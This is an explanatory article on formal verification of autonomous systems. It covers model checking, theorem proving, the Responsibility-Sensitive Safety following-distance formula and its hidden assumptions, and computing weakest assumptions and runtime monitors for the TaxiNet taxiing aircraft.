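# Formal models of autonomous systems: what they reveal about assumptions, unsafe behaviour and compliance

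## What is a formal model of an autonomous system, and what does checking it produce?

A formal model describes a system in a language with exact mathematical meaning. It defines every behaviour the system can have, so a computer program can examine all of them, including those no test engineer thought to try. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) defines autonomous systems as those that decide for themselves what to do and when to do it, such as driverless cars and unmanned aircraft. Formal models are well suited to these systems because road tests and simulations can only sample their behaviour.

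A formal model of an autonomous system usually has two parts. One describes the controller, which selects actions. The other, the environment model, describes everything outside the controller, such as other cars, physics and sensor readings. The engineer also writes a specification, which states in logic the property the system must have. Checking the model against the specification produces either a guarantee that the model satisfies it or a counterexample, which shows step by step how the model can violate it.

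### States, transitions and traces

Most models in this field are transition systems. *Counterexample Classification* (Vick, Kang and Tripakis, 2021) defines one using a set of variables, a condition on their initial values, and a transition relation, which links their current values to their possible next values. A state assigns a value to every variable.

Two variables are enough to model a robot that rolls down a corridor towards a wall. The distance to the wall, *d*, runs from 0 to 5 tiles, and 0 means a collision. The speed, *v*, is 0 or 1 tile per step. At the start, *d* = 5 and *v* = 0. In each step the robot first moves, so that *d*′ = *d* − *v* (the prime marks the next value), and the controller then sets a new speed, *v*′. If *d*′ is 2 or more, *v*′ can be 0 or 1. If *d*′ is less than 2, *v*′ must be 0.

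A state in a transition system can have more than one successor, as *OVERT* (2021), a paper on verifying neural network controllers, notes. Here the modeller deliberately leaves the choice between 0 and 1 open so that the model covers every controller that obeys the braking rule, whether it moves slowly or quickly.

A trace is a sequence of states that begins in an initial state and follows the transition relation at every step. If we write states as (*d*, *v*), one trace of the robot is (5,0), (5,1), (4,1), (3,0), in which it sets off, covers two tiles and stops. An invariant is a condition that holds in every reachable state. The robot has twelve states, nine of which are reachable. None of those nine has *d* = 0, so "*d* ≥ 1" is an invariant.

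Listing states works for a corridor of five tiles, but an inductive invariant works better for a corridor of any length. *Invariant Checking for SMT-based Systems with Quantifiers* (2024) defines an inductive invariant as a condition that is true at the start and that every transition preserves. The condition *d* ≥ 1 does not qualify, because the state (1,1) satisfies it and the next state has *d* = 0. The robot can never reach (1,1), but the condition does not rule that state out. The stronger condition *d* − *v* ≥ 1 does qualify. The next distance is *d* − *v*, which is at least 1, and the controller sets the speed to 1 only when that distance is at least 2, so the condition holds again after the step. Since *v* is never negative, *d* ≥ 1 follows.

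Specifications also need to express when conditions hold, and temporal logic does this with two main operators. "Always", written □, means that a condition holds at every moment of a trace. "Eventually", written ◇, means that it holds at some moment. The robot satisfies □(*d* ≥ 1), which means it never hits the wall. It does not satisfy ◇(*d* = 1), "it eventually reaches the last tile before the wall", because the transition relation allows it to stand at *d* = 5 forever. The first formula is a safety property (nothing bad happens) and the second is a liveness property (something good happens). A parked car can meet a specification that contains only safety properties, so engineers combine the operators. For example, □(battery low ⇒ ◇ at charger) requires that whenever the battery is low, the robot eventually gets to the charger.

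### Three ways of checking

Model checking takes a transition system, normally a finite one, and a formula in temporal logic. It searches the states exhaustively and returns either "true" or a counterexample. For the corridor robot and □(*d* ≥ 1) the answer is "true". If the programmer gets the braking threshold wrong by one, so that the robot may keep rolling when *d*′ is 1, the tool returns (5,0), (5,1), (4,1), (3,1), (2,1), (1,1), (0,0), and an engineer can follow that trace back to the faulty rule. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) remark that some people use the method only for the counterexamples. Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Sifakis independently in France founded the field in 1981, after Amir Pnueli had proposed temporal logic for reasoning about programs that run without end.

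The number of states limits exhaustive search. If *n* components run side by side and each has *m* states, the whole system can have *m*ⁿ states, so ten components with ten states each can produce ten billion. This growth is called the "state explosion" problem. Clarke and colleagues estimate that tools can comfortably store about a million states one by one. For larger models, tools represent large sets of states compactly, or the modeller leaves out detail.

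Theorem proving takes the model and the specification as logical formulas, plus any guidance the user supplies (often the inductive invariant), and returns a computer-checked proof. The argument above about *d* − *v* ≥ 1 is a small example of such a proof, and it works for any length of corridor. The method's main attraction is that proofs can deal with infinitely many states, as Luckcuck (2020) notes in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*. Its drawback is that when a proof attempt gets stuck, the system may be unsafe, or the user may simply not have found the right invariant yet. For example, "*d* ≥ 1" is true of the robot but fails the induction.

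Probabilistic model checking takes a model whose transitions have probabilities, along with a question about the model, and returns a number. The model may be a Markov chain, in which chance determines every step, or a Markov decision process, in which some choices are left open and chance determines the rest. Suppose each command to stop the rolling robot fails with probability 0.01 and leaves it rolling. The probability that it ever hits the wall is then at most 0.01. It is 0.01 if the controller rolls the robot all the way to the last tile, and 0 if the controller never sets off. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) lists questions such as whether the mean time to failure is at least 200 hours, and how a robot can maximise the probability of inspecting three sensors in any order while avoiding a hazard. The second kind of question, for which the tool computes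 the plan as well as checking it, has become common in robotics. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe mobile robots in offices and care homes whose software repeated such computations as the robots' map of the building changed.

The resulting number depends on the probabilities in the model. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) observe in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* that a tool can explore the outcomes of a behaviour only after somebody has written its probability into the environment model. The result therefore leaves out any behaviour that nobody foresaw.

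In practice, model checking is much more common than theorem proving. Luckcuck and colleagues examined 63 papers on robots from 2007 to 2018 and found 32 uses of model checking and 3 of theorem proving. A successor survey by Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, covers 181 papers up to 2024 and found 130 uses of model checking and 18 of theorem proving. In that survey, 21 papers state their properties in a probabilistic temporal logic. The exact proportions deserve little weight because Azaiez and colleagues included "model checking" and "theorem proving" in their search terms, which they warn may have inflated both counts. Engineers can also use both methods together. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) applies them to models in RoboChart, a modelling language for robots.

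### Why continuous motion needs hybrid models

Dividing space into tiles and time into ticks works better for modelling a decision than for modelling a moving car. At 20 metres per second, a car covers 20 metres between two ticks of a one-second clock, so a model that records positions only at the ticks can miss a collision when two cars drive through each other.

A hybrid model closes the gap by mixing discrete decisions with differential equations. At certain moments the controller switches mode, say from accelerating to braking. Between those moments position and speed change continuously: position at the rate *v*, and speed at the rate *a* while accelerating or −*b* while braking. The safety condition changes accordingly. A car that brakes at once needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop. If the controller makes a decision only every *ε* seconds, and the car may accelerate in the meantime, then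 accelerating is safe only when the gap to a stationary obstacle is larger than

*vε* + *aε*²/2 + (*v* + *aε*)²/(2*b*).

The first two terms are the distance covered before the next decision, and the last is the braking distance from the higher speed. With *v* = 20, *a* = 2, *b* = 5 and *ε* = 0.1 (in metres and seconds), the total is 42.8 metres, compared with 40 for immediate braking. No search through states can establish such a condition for every real-valued speed and position, because there are infinitely many, so theorem proving is a natural choice here. Luckcuck reports that Mitsch and others produced a proof of this kind for a ground rover. They modelled the rover and its surroundings in differential dynamic logic, a logic for hybrid systems, and proved that the rover keeps its distance from both stationary and moving obstacles. The prover carried out 85% of the steps automatically.

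Few papers so far describe the system with differential equations. Azaiez and colleagues count 12, compared with 117 that use state-transition models.

### An agent with two rules

Many researchers avoid the continuous part by separating it from the decisions. Fisher and colleagues set out this approach in 2013, drawing on layered designs for autonomous systems and on formal verification of "rational agents". These are programs that explicitly record their beliefs (stored facts, which may be wrong), goals and intentions. In an aircraft with a layered design, an autopilot does the flying, and the agent above it chooses the destination or reacts to a fault. The agent receives yes-or-no signals, such as whether a reading has passed a threshold, and rarely uses exact sensor values. Its decisions therefore form a discrete system that a model checker can search.

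*Verifying Autonomous Systems*, a later paper by Dennis with the same title, gives the smallest example. Its agent has two rules. If it believes there is an obstacle, it stops, and if it believes there is a path, it follows it. The specification requires the agent to try to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. The two possible beliefs give four input combinations, and the outcome depends on which rule has priority.

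| Obstacle believed | Path believed | "Stop" has priority | "Follow" has priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no command | no command |
| yes | no | stop | stop |
| no | yes | follow | follow |
| yes | yes | stop | follow: violation |

The right and wrong programs differ only in the last row. A tester who tried an obstacle and a path separately would have passed both programs. According to Dennis, mistakes about what to do when several things happen at once are typical of the errors her group's method detects. Four cases are easy to check by hand, but *k* beliefs give 2ᵏ combinations at every step, and the order in which they arrive can matter too. Her group's model checker runs the agent program itself, supplies the inputs at random and explores every branch.

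The resulting guarantee covers only what the agent tries to do, given its beliefs, a limit Fisher and colleagues chose deliberately. For a rescue robot, they verified that whenever it believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. This holds even if the sensors miss a person under rubble. They could not prove that a satellite stays on its path, since a broken fuel line may knock it off, but they could prove that once the satellite believes it is off the path, it forms the intention to return.

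Fisher and colleagues give two reasons for proving only that the system makes correct choices given its beliefs. Nobody has a precise model of the real world, so nobody can support a claim about outcomes. People also judge each other in much the same way, by whether someone made a competent decision on the information available. The second reason is weaker, because a driver's licence involves an eye test, whereas this proof gives the same result for a robot with a good camera and a robot with a broken one. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge this by treating the accuracy of the system's beliefs as a separate question from the one their article deals with.

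### From the model to the machine

To get from a proof about the agent to a claim about the robot, one has to state what connects them. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, do this in one line, for machines in which software controls a physical process:

(*m*, *x* ⊨ *Ĝ*) ∧ (*u* ⊨ *A*) ⇒ (*w*, *e* ⊨ *G*), where *u* = (*w*, *e*, *m*, *x*).

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". *m* is the model, and *x* is the material used to build it, such as training data or calibration logs. *w* is the deployed system, and *e* is the conditions it operates in. *Ĝ* is the guarantee proved for the model, *G* is the corresponding claim about the deployed system, and *A* is the set of assumptions linking the model to the deployed system. The formula means that if the model has the property, and the assumptions hold for this particular pairing of model and machine, then the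 deployed system has the property too.

For the two-rule agent, *Ĝ* is the verified statement that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. *G*, the property a pedestrian cares about, is that the robot does stop when there is one. *A* must contain all the assumptions needed to infer *G* from *Ĝ*, and model checking the agent tests none of them. They are that the perception software registers every obstacle early enough, that the stop command reaches the brakes, and that the brakes work on this floor.

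The rule is best read as requiring *A* to include every assumption the conclusion depends on. It gives no method for finding them, and if one is missing, the conclusion does not follow, however careful the proof of *Ĝ*. Li and colleagues, who collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers, also require that an assumption be something that could turn out false. They discarded statements that the environment behaves reasonably, because no observation could contradict them. One assumption that could turn out false is "no distribution shift", meaning that the system's operating data follow the same statistical distribution as the data used to train and calibrate it. Engineers can test for that, and a runtime monitor, a program that watches the system while it operates, can check some other assumptions. When an assumption fails, *G* may still be true, but the proof is no longer a reason to believe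 it.

The rule covers only guarantees, but a counterexample is also a fact about the model. Someone has to check whether the real machine could follow the same trace, or whether the trace depends on a combination of inputs that the sensors never deliver. The two-rule agent could clearly follow its trace, which requires only an obstacle on the path.

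## How does building a model bring hidden assumptions into the open?

A guarantee about a model applies to the real machine only if somebody has listed the assumptions that connect them, and many of these are so obvious that engineers don't think of them. Few would write in a drone's requirements that a parked drone stays where it is. Model checking doesn't take such facts into account unless they are in the model, so leaving one out can cause the check to fail.

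Building and checking a formal model exposes hidden assumptions at three points. When writing the environment model, the engineer has to state what other cars, people and equipment may do. A proof may then fail until the engineer adds a condition. The tool may also return a counterexample that looks absurd, and the engineer has to state why it cannot happen.

### A drone in a world without rules

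In *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*, Dinh and Holvoet checked the decision software of a drone that inspects pylons. The software amounts to a table that lists which actions to execute for each of the 221,184 combinations of 16 variables. The variables include whether the drone is flying and whether the radio link is stable, degraded or lost, and the 17 possible actions include "take off" and "land". The drone must always land at a predefined landing zone, never fly without permission, and notify its human operator of problems such as a low battery. In normal circumstances, it should also eventually complete the inspection.

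Dinh and Holvoet began with an environment model in which every variable could take any value in its range at each step, so a drone could be on the ground at one moment and in the air somewhere else at the next, without having taken off. For each requirement, they ran the check, read the counterexample, added an assumption to exclude it, and repeated this until the tool found no more violations.

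Some of the assumptions state obvious facts about drones, such as that the drone can change its location only while flying. Others describe what its actions achieve, such as that if it keeps executing "take off", it will eventually be flying. Two concern the operator, who is assumed to eventually give permission to start and never withdraw it. The most doubtful assumption is that the radio link is never lost. Real links do get lost, but a drone without a link cannot notify anybody, so no decision software could meet the notification requirement without some such assumption. Once the assumption is written down, the operator knows that silence from the drone may mean the link is lost, not that there is nothing to report.

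Dinh and Holvoet also assume that the drone always reads its variables correctly, and no counterexample could have led them to that assumption. Their model uses a single variable for both whether the drone is flying and the software's reading of whether it is, so the two can never differ in a trace. Checking can expose a sensor error only if the modeller has given the fact and the reading separate variables.

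The engineer also decides how much each new assumption excludes. Many assumptions would remove the same bad trace, and an unnecessarily strong one would also pass the check. This is one reason to compute assumptions automatically.

Reading one counterexample after another is practical only with a fast tool. Dinh and Holvoet tried five model checkers and gave each 20 minutes per requirement. Only Alloy and NuSMV could confirm all four requirements for the full table. Alloy took one to four seconds per requirement, and NuSMV took less than one. Alloy's result is weaker because it searched only traces of up to 50 steps. ProB and TLC, which store states one by one, did not return a counterexample when the assumptions were missing, so an engineer using either would not have learned which assumptions to add.

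When a car can hand control back to its driver, the driver is part of the car's environment, so the modeller has to specify how the driver behaves. Alotaibi (2024), in *A Rigorous Analysis Template Process to Capture the Safety Properties*, studies automated lane centring combined with a system that monitors the driver's alertness. The method starts with a hazard analysis, which identifies when giving or withholding each command would be dangerous. It then expresses the results in Event-B, a modelling language with proof tools, and adds detail layer by layer. The last layer introduces a timer for the driver's intervention, with one response window before the alert and one after it. To set this timer, the modeller has to turn "the driver takes over when necessary" into an assumption about how long the driver may take.

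### The following-distance rule

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical driving rules from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) concede that no car can guarantee to avoid every accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if the cars around it close in, and it could avoid such positions only by never driving. A proof of safety must therefore assume something about other drivers. RSS takes its assumptions from the legal idea of a duty of care, under which drivers must take reasonable care and may make reasonable assumptions about what others will do.

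The simplest RSS rule concerns a car that follows another in a single lane. In the worst case, the lead car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating, and the rear car starts to brake only when its response time is over. To avoid a collision it needs a gap of at least

*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*₁) − *v*₂²/(2*b*₂),

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*₁ is the speed of the rear car and *v*₂ that of the lead car. The response time is *ρ*, and *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during it. The rear car guarantees to brake at *b*₁ or harder, and *b*₂ is the hardest braking it expects of the lead car. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, as for a stationary obstacle, and the fourth subtracts the distance the lead car covers while it brakes. When the gap falls below *d*, the rear car must respond by braking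 at *b*₁ or harder after at most *ρ* seconds.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at a guaranteed 4 m/s², while the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.4 metres during the response time and 124 metres while braking. The lead car covers 56 metres before it stops, so the required gap is about 83 metres. If the rear car's guaranteed braking is a quarter lower, at 3 m/s², its braking distance grows to 165 metres and the required gap grows by half, to about 124.5 metres.

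The value of *b*₂ expresses an assumption about the environment, that the lead car will never brake harder than this. The rear car cannot know how good the lead car's brakes are, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that if the lead car does brake harder, the proof fails and there may be an accident. An infinite *b*₂ would cover every case, but it would mean treating each car ahead as if it stood still. In the first example, that would require a gap of 139 metres, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should set the value. The rule also assumes that cars never drive backwards. They remark that if a lead car rolls back down a hill into the car behind, common sense holds the lead car responsible, and they use a separate formula for cars that move towards each other.

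A collision is still possible if a comet hits the lead car and stops it dead. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, ignores this case because nobody would hold the rear car responsible. The drone's jump across a field was excluded for a different kind of reason, which is that a parked drone cannot jump. The comet case does end in a collision, so what RSS proves is partly a claim about blame. Hasuo describes the framework as a set of contracts, in which each car may assume that the others act responsibly and must guarantee that it does so itself.

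The proof of the formula also requires the rear car to brake less hard than the lead car (*b*₁ < *b*₂). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave this condition out of the statement of their result, and it appears only as an inequality halfway through the proof. If the two cars have the same speed at some moment while both are braking, the condition ensures that the lead car is slower from then on, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and only those two moments need to be checked.

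Without the condition, that step fails. If the braking figures are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the lead car at 4, the formula gives −35 metres, which means a required gap of zero. But by the end of the response time, the rear car is 3.5 m/s faster than the lead car and has closed in by 0.9 metres. It closes in by another 1.5 metres before its better brakes bring the two speeds level. If the initial gap was less than 2.4 metres, the cars collide, even though the rear car's calculated stopping point lies well behind the lead car's. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found this kind of collision when they modelled the manoeuvre, partly in the simulation tool Ptolemy II, and added a second formula to cover it. Few people would follow that closely at motorway speed, so the practical harm is probably small, but software that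 relied on the original formula alone would treat the gap as safe.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, had to write the condition down because they carried out the proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. Their theorem assumes that the rear car is behind the lead car at a safe distance, that the response time and acceleration are positive, that *b*₁ is positive and less than *b*₂, and that neither car reverses. Under these conditions, they proved that the cars never collide and that the formula gives the smallest safe gap.

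### What the braking figures take for granted

A prover takes *b*₁ as given and does not check whether a real car can brake that hard. Koopman and colleagues examined the physics behind this number. Friction between the tyres and the road limits how hard a car can brake, and that friction equals a coefficient *μ* times the force pressing the car onto the road. A slope reduces this force, and on the way down gravity also pulls the car forward. On a slippery road with *μ* = 0.4, a car can brake at about 3.9 m/s² on the flat but only at about 2.9 m/s² on a 10% descent. A hill alone can therefore bring the first calculation above close to the second. Bends also use up grip, and brakes lose force when they are hot, wet or worn.

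The risk with the lead car is that it brakes harder than expected, since owners fit stronger brakes and grippier tyres. The friction coefficient *μ* can exceed 1 for some materials, so a rigorous proof cannot cap the lead car's braking without restricting the tyres that people may use. The two cars may also be on different surfaces. In snow, the lead car may brake on a cleared track while the follower, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice.

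Koopman and colleagues show how much the braking assumptions matter by calculating the safe gap at 25 m/s for different ranges of braking. The gap runs from 1.4 metres, for a car with strong brakes behind one with weak brakes, to 727 metres, for a car that can barely brake behind one that stops almost at once. A single worst-case figure would therefore be useless on a dry road in summer. They also list events that break the assumptions during the manoeuvre, such as a spilled cargo of slime eels, or a boulder that falls onto the road and stops the lead car. The boulder has the same effect on the rear car as Hasuo's comet, but is much more plausible on a mountain road.

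Part of the proponents' reply is in the same paper, because Weast worked at Intel, which funded the research and owned Mobileye at the time. The three keep the original formula for common situations but change how the car chooses its input values. They divide the conditions in which the car may drive into many small regions, such as flat dry roads or icy hills, each with its own braking limits. Engineers prove the rule safe within each region, and the car identifies its current region as it drives. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already allowed for different values on wet roads, ice and snow.

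Koopman and colleagues concede that this may look like "just shuffling uncertainty around". The proof now depends on the car having picked the right region, and they leave the mathematics of that choice to future work. Their scheme does at least put the uncertainty into one assumption that engineers can test. Strauss and Mitsch point out that if the model included tyre friction instead, the equations of motion would no longer have closed-form solutions, so the proof would need more advanced methods.

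### A standard for stating assumptions

IEEE 2846, an industry standard published by the engineering association IEEE (2022), defines a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users in a set of driving scenarios. Developers must consider these assumptions when they build safety models. The lead car's hardest braking in the RSS formula is an assumption of this kind. The standard also describes ways to check whether a safety model takes the minimum set into account. Weast chaired the working group responsible for the standard for more than two years before stepping down, according to a status report by IEEE (2022), so the standard can also count as part of the proponents' reply.

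The 2022 edition is still the basic text. An amendment, 2846a-2025, adds lane-change scenarios and more types of road user. In May 2026, IEEE (2026) reported that the approved draft was on sale and that the formal version would follow in the summer. A companion guide, IEEE 3321-2024, explains how developers can choose and validate values for the assumptions.

IEEE's working group excludes errors of perception and prediction from the standard's scope and warns that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. Because the minimum set of assumptions concerns other road users, a developer could apparently cover all of it without writing down the road grip that the car's own braking depends on. Who decides what is reasonable also differs from what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed. In May 2026 the group's eight voting members were all companies, including Waymo, Nvidia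 and Zoox, and regulators attended occasionally as observers.

### What researchers write down

Li and colleagues looked for a wider pattern in 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. Of these, 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance (methods that check or correct a system while it operates). They marked 321 guarantees and the 423 assumptions behind them, using phrases such as "assume", "given" and "provided that" as cues. They then gave every assumption one or more of 14 tags and sorted the tags into four groups.

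| Group | Share of tags | Examples of what the assumptions concern |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | mathematical form of the model, how well it fits the machine |
| External constraints | 19.0% | other agents, human behaviour, faults, simulators |
| Physical | 18.7% | physics, actuator limits, timing, starting state |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | sensor noise and delay, reliability of object detection |

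Because one assumption can carry several tags, these percentages, including the 53.8% for modelling, are shares of the 637 tags, not of the 423 assumptions. The largest tag, for the abstract form of the model, accounts for 35.5%. Li and colleagues warn that some assumptions with this tag may have belonged under sensing, perception or neural networks.

Safety is the most common kind of guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee tags. Perception assumptions make up a smaller share of the support for safety guarantees than for guarantees about performance or about whether a workable plan exists. This is surprising, because a car cannot brake for a pedestrian it has failed to detect. Li and colleagues single out a paper by Yang and Ozay as an example of how to state a perception assumption. Its safety proof holds only if, in any run of *m* consecutive measurements, at most *k* are missing. The survey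 also found that many safety guarantees hold only from certain starting states. For example, Strauss and Mitsch's theorem covers only cars that begin at a safe distance.

The survey cannot count assumptions that appear nowhere in a paper. A figure of 8.5% could mean that researchers depend on good sensing without stating it, as Li and colleagues interpret it, or that many of the researchers' proofs concern parts of a system where sensing plays little role. Li and colleagues add that page limits and writing habits may explain some omissions, and that engineers of deployed systems may well record what published papers leave out. The survey's search terms also favoured work on modelling and verification over studies of perception or deployment.

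Such a count can miss unstated assumptions, as the RSS formula shows. A careful reader marking up the original proof would find the condition *b*₁ < *b*₂, which is written in symbols, but not the assumption about slope, which appears in neither the formula nor its proof. Koopman and colleagues found that assumption by asking what must be true of a road for a car to be able to brake at *b*₁.

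## Can the assumptions be computed instead of guessed?

If the part of the system under analysis has a finite model, a program can work backwards to an assumption, as Koopman and colleagues did by hand. The program starts from the states that violate the specification and works out what the rest of the system must do to keep the model from reaching them. This also determines how much to exclude, which Dinh and Holvoet had to decide by hand after each counterexample.

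### Splitting the system in two

The method relies on assume-guarantee reasoning, which checks one part of a system under an assumption about the other parts. Its basic statement is a triple, ⟨*A*, *M*, *P*⟩. The triple is true if every system that contains the component *M* and satisfies the assumption *A* also satisfies the property *P*. The simplest proof rule combines two triples:

if ⟨*A*, *M*₁, *P*⟩ and ⟨true, *M*₂, *A*⟩, then ⟨true, *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂, *P*⟩.

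The symbol ∥ means that the two components run side by side, and "true" stands for an assumption that excludes nothing. In words, if *M*₁ is safe whenever *A* holds, and *M*₂ always makes *A* hold, then the two together are safe. This avoids having to search a model of the whole system, which may be far too large.

The rule does not provide a way to find *A*. If *A* is too weak, *M*₁ is not safe under it, and if *A* is too strong, *M*₂ may fail to satisfy it even though the whole system is safe. The weakest assumption, which *M*₂ satisfies if and only if *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂ satisfies *P*, avoids both problems.

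Suppose the corridor robot gets its distance to the wall from a sensor, rolls whenever the reading is 2 or more, and stops otherwise. The weakest assumption that keeps it safe is that the reading is below 2 whenever the true distance is 1. The sensor doesn't have to be exact, because all other errors are harmless. A reading that is too low only makes the robot stop early, and a reading of 5 at a true distance of 3 lets it roll onto a tile that is safe to enter. If the sensor breaks the condition even once, the robot hits the wall one step later, so no weaker condition would be enough.

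### The TaxiNet aircraft

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) computed the weakest assumption for an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. TaxiNet, a 24-layer neural network, uses camera images of the taxiway to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it points, and a controller steers accordingly. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

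Here *M*₁ is the controller together with the aircraft's motion, and *M*₂ is the camera together with the network. The coarsest model of *M*₁ has three positions (left, centre and right, with boundaries 2.7 metres either side of the line) and three headings (left, straight and right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees), which combine to form a grid of nine cells. The controller can go straight, turn left or turn right. *M*₂ is not modelled, so its estimate at each step can be any of the nine cells, however wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues chose this pessimistic view because even accurate networks can fail on unusual or manipulated images.

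They first checked *M*₁ with perfect estimates, to find any faults in the controller itself, and the tool reported no errors. That check covers very little, because the modelled aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight, and never leaves that cell when its estimates are correct. Applying the model's rules by hand to the six other cells the aircraft can reach gives a better reason for confidence. From each of them, correct estimates bring it back to the centre in at most three moves.

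The program then computes the weakest assumption in five steps.

1. **Compose.** The program combines *M*₁ with an error automaton, which moves to a special error state as soon as the aircraft breaks a limit. It then hides all actions except those at the interface between *M*₁ and *M*₂, which are updates of the true cell and the network's estimates. The steering commands, for example, become hidden.
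2. **Propagate errors backwards.** If a hidden action or an update of the true cell leads to the error state, the program treats the state before it as an error too, because the network cannot prevent either event. It repeats this until only estimates lead to the error state.
3. **Determinise.** The same visible sequence may lead to several different states of the model. The program merges them into one, and if any of them is an error, the merged state is an error.
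4. **Complete.** *M*₁ never produces some of the possible sequences. The program sends these to an extra "sink" state, so that the assumption does not restrict them.
5. **Remove the error state.** The program deletes this state and every transition into it. The sequences that remain are the ones that keep *M*₁ safe.

A 2002 version of the algorithm propagated errors only over hidden actions. Păsăreanu and colleagues also propagated them over updates of the true cell, because the network can only observe where the aircraft is, so an assumption that kept the aircraft safe by blocking its move into a cell would be useless.

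### Which wrong estimates matter

Suppose the aircraft is right of the centre line and pointing right. Only a left turn keeps it within its limits, because it leaves the taxiway if it goes straight and exceeds the permitted heading if it turns right. The table shows what happens for each estimate the network could give.

| Estimated position | Estimated heading: left | Estimated heading: straight | Estimated heading: right |
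|---|---|---|---|
| Left | turns right: heading violation | turns right: heading violation | goes straight: off the taxiway |
| Centre | turns right: heading violation | goes straight: off the taxiway | turns left: safe |
| Right | goes straight: off the taxiway | turns left: safe | turns left: safe |

A second program extracts requirements of this kind from the error transitions that remain after step 3. This requirement applies when the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right. The network must then report "centre, pointing right", "right, pointing straight" or "right, pointing right". Two of these estimates are wrong but harmless, because they lead to the same command as the correct one.

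In practice, the network's estimate is safe much more often than it is correct. A companion study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), uses 11,108 labelled images from the industrial partner to count how often the network confuses one heading with another. Of 7,035 images taken with the aircraft pointing straight, the network classified 4,748 correctly (67.5%) and mistook 2,139 for a left heading. When the aircraft pointed right, the network was correct 51.6% of the time. The model treats errors in position and heading as independent, so the published rates can be multiplied. In the table's situation, this gives a 31% chance that the network identifies the exact cell and a 74% chance that it gives one of the three safe estimates.

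The remaining 26% is still far too high for an aircraft, and the network's most common mistake leads to this situation. When the aircraft is centred and pointing straight, the network classifies its heading as left about 30% of the time. The controller then turns right, which puts the aircraft to the right of the line and pointing right.

Testers can check these local requirements on single labelled images, without a sequence from a taxiing aircraft. The requirements are stricter than the weakest assumption, so a network that always met them would also satisfy that assumption. They are looser than the usual standard of a correct answer for every image. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest training networks to meet them instead, though they did not try this. They report that the industrial partner uses the requirements to help decide what to demand of the network.

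### Using the assumption as a monitor

A taxiing aircraft has no independent way to determine its true cell, which is why it needs the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore computed a second assumption, for use during operation, that refers only to the network's estimates. A runtime monitor can check the network's output against this assumption and abort when the next estimate would violate it.

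This assumption is much smaller than *M*₁. For the nine-cell grid, it has 7 states and *M*₁ has 99. For the finest grid tested, with 101 positions and three headings, it has 301 states and *M*₁ has 92,709. A laptop took about 82 seconds to compute it for that grid. The computation time grows quickly, though, and going from 51 positions to 101 made *M*₁ about four times larger and the computation 28 times longer.

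The size is only seven because the aircraft can reach only seven cells, and the sizes for the finer grids fit the same count. The aircraft's starting cell is known and its modelled motion involves no chance, so the estimates determine the commands and the commands determine the true cell. The monitor in effect tracks the aircraft by dead reckoning, so its guarantee depends on the real aircraft moving exactly as the model does. If a gust pushed the aircraft one cell to the right, the monitor would be tracking the wrong cell and could accept an estimate that leads off the taxiway. If a modeller added gusts to *M*₁, Step 3 would merge all the cells where the aircraft might be, and the monitor would accept only estimates that are safe in all of them.

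Păsăreanu and colleagues also added the network's measured error rates to the model and used probabilistic model checking to find out how often the monitor would intervene. With the monitor in place, the modelled aircraft never broke its limits. But the probability that the network breaks the assumption tended towards 1 as the run got longer for both versions of the network, though more slowly for the more accurate one.

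The same would happen with any network whose error rates stay above zero. Suppose that, from every cell, the probability of breaking the assumption within the next *n* steps is at least *p*. The probability of getting through *k* such stretches without a violation is then at most (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which approaches zero as *k* grows. A better network makes *p* smaller, but the limit is still zero. The risk builds up fast for TaxiNet, where the published error rates imply a probability of about 8% that the monitor aborts within the first two estimates.

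The monitor thus keeps the aircraft on the taxiway by aborting, and a long enough journey will end in an abort. Rare aborts may be acceptable on the ground, where an aircraft can stop and wait for a pilot. An aircraft in the air cannot stop, so a similar monitor there would need some other safe response. One way to reduce aborts is to discard doubtful images and read the camera again. The companion study by Păsăreanu and colleagues tested such a filter, which accepted 82.1% of the images.

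### Weakest for one interface and one grid

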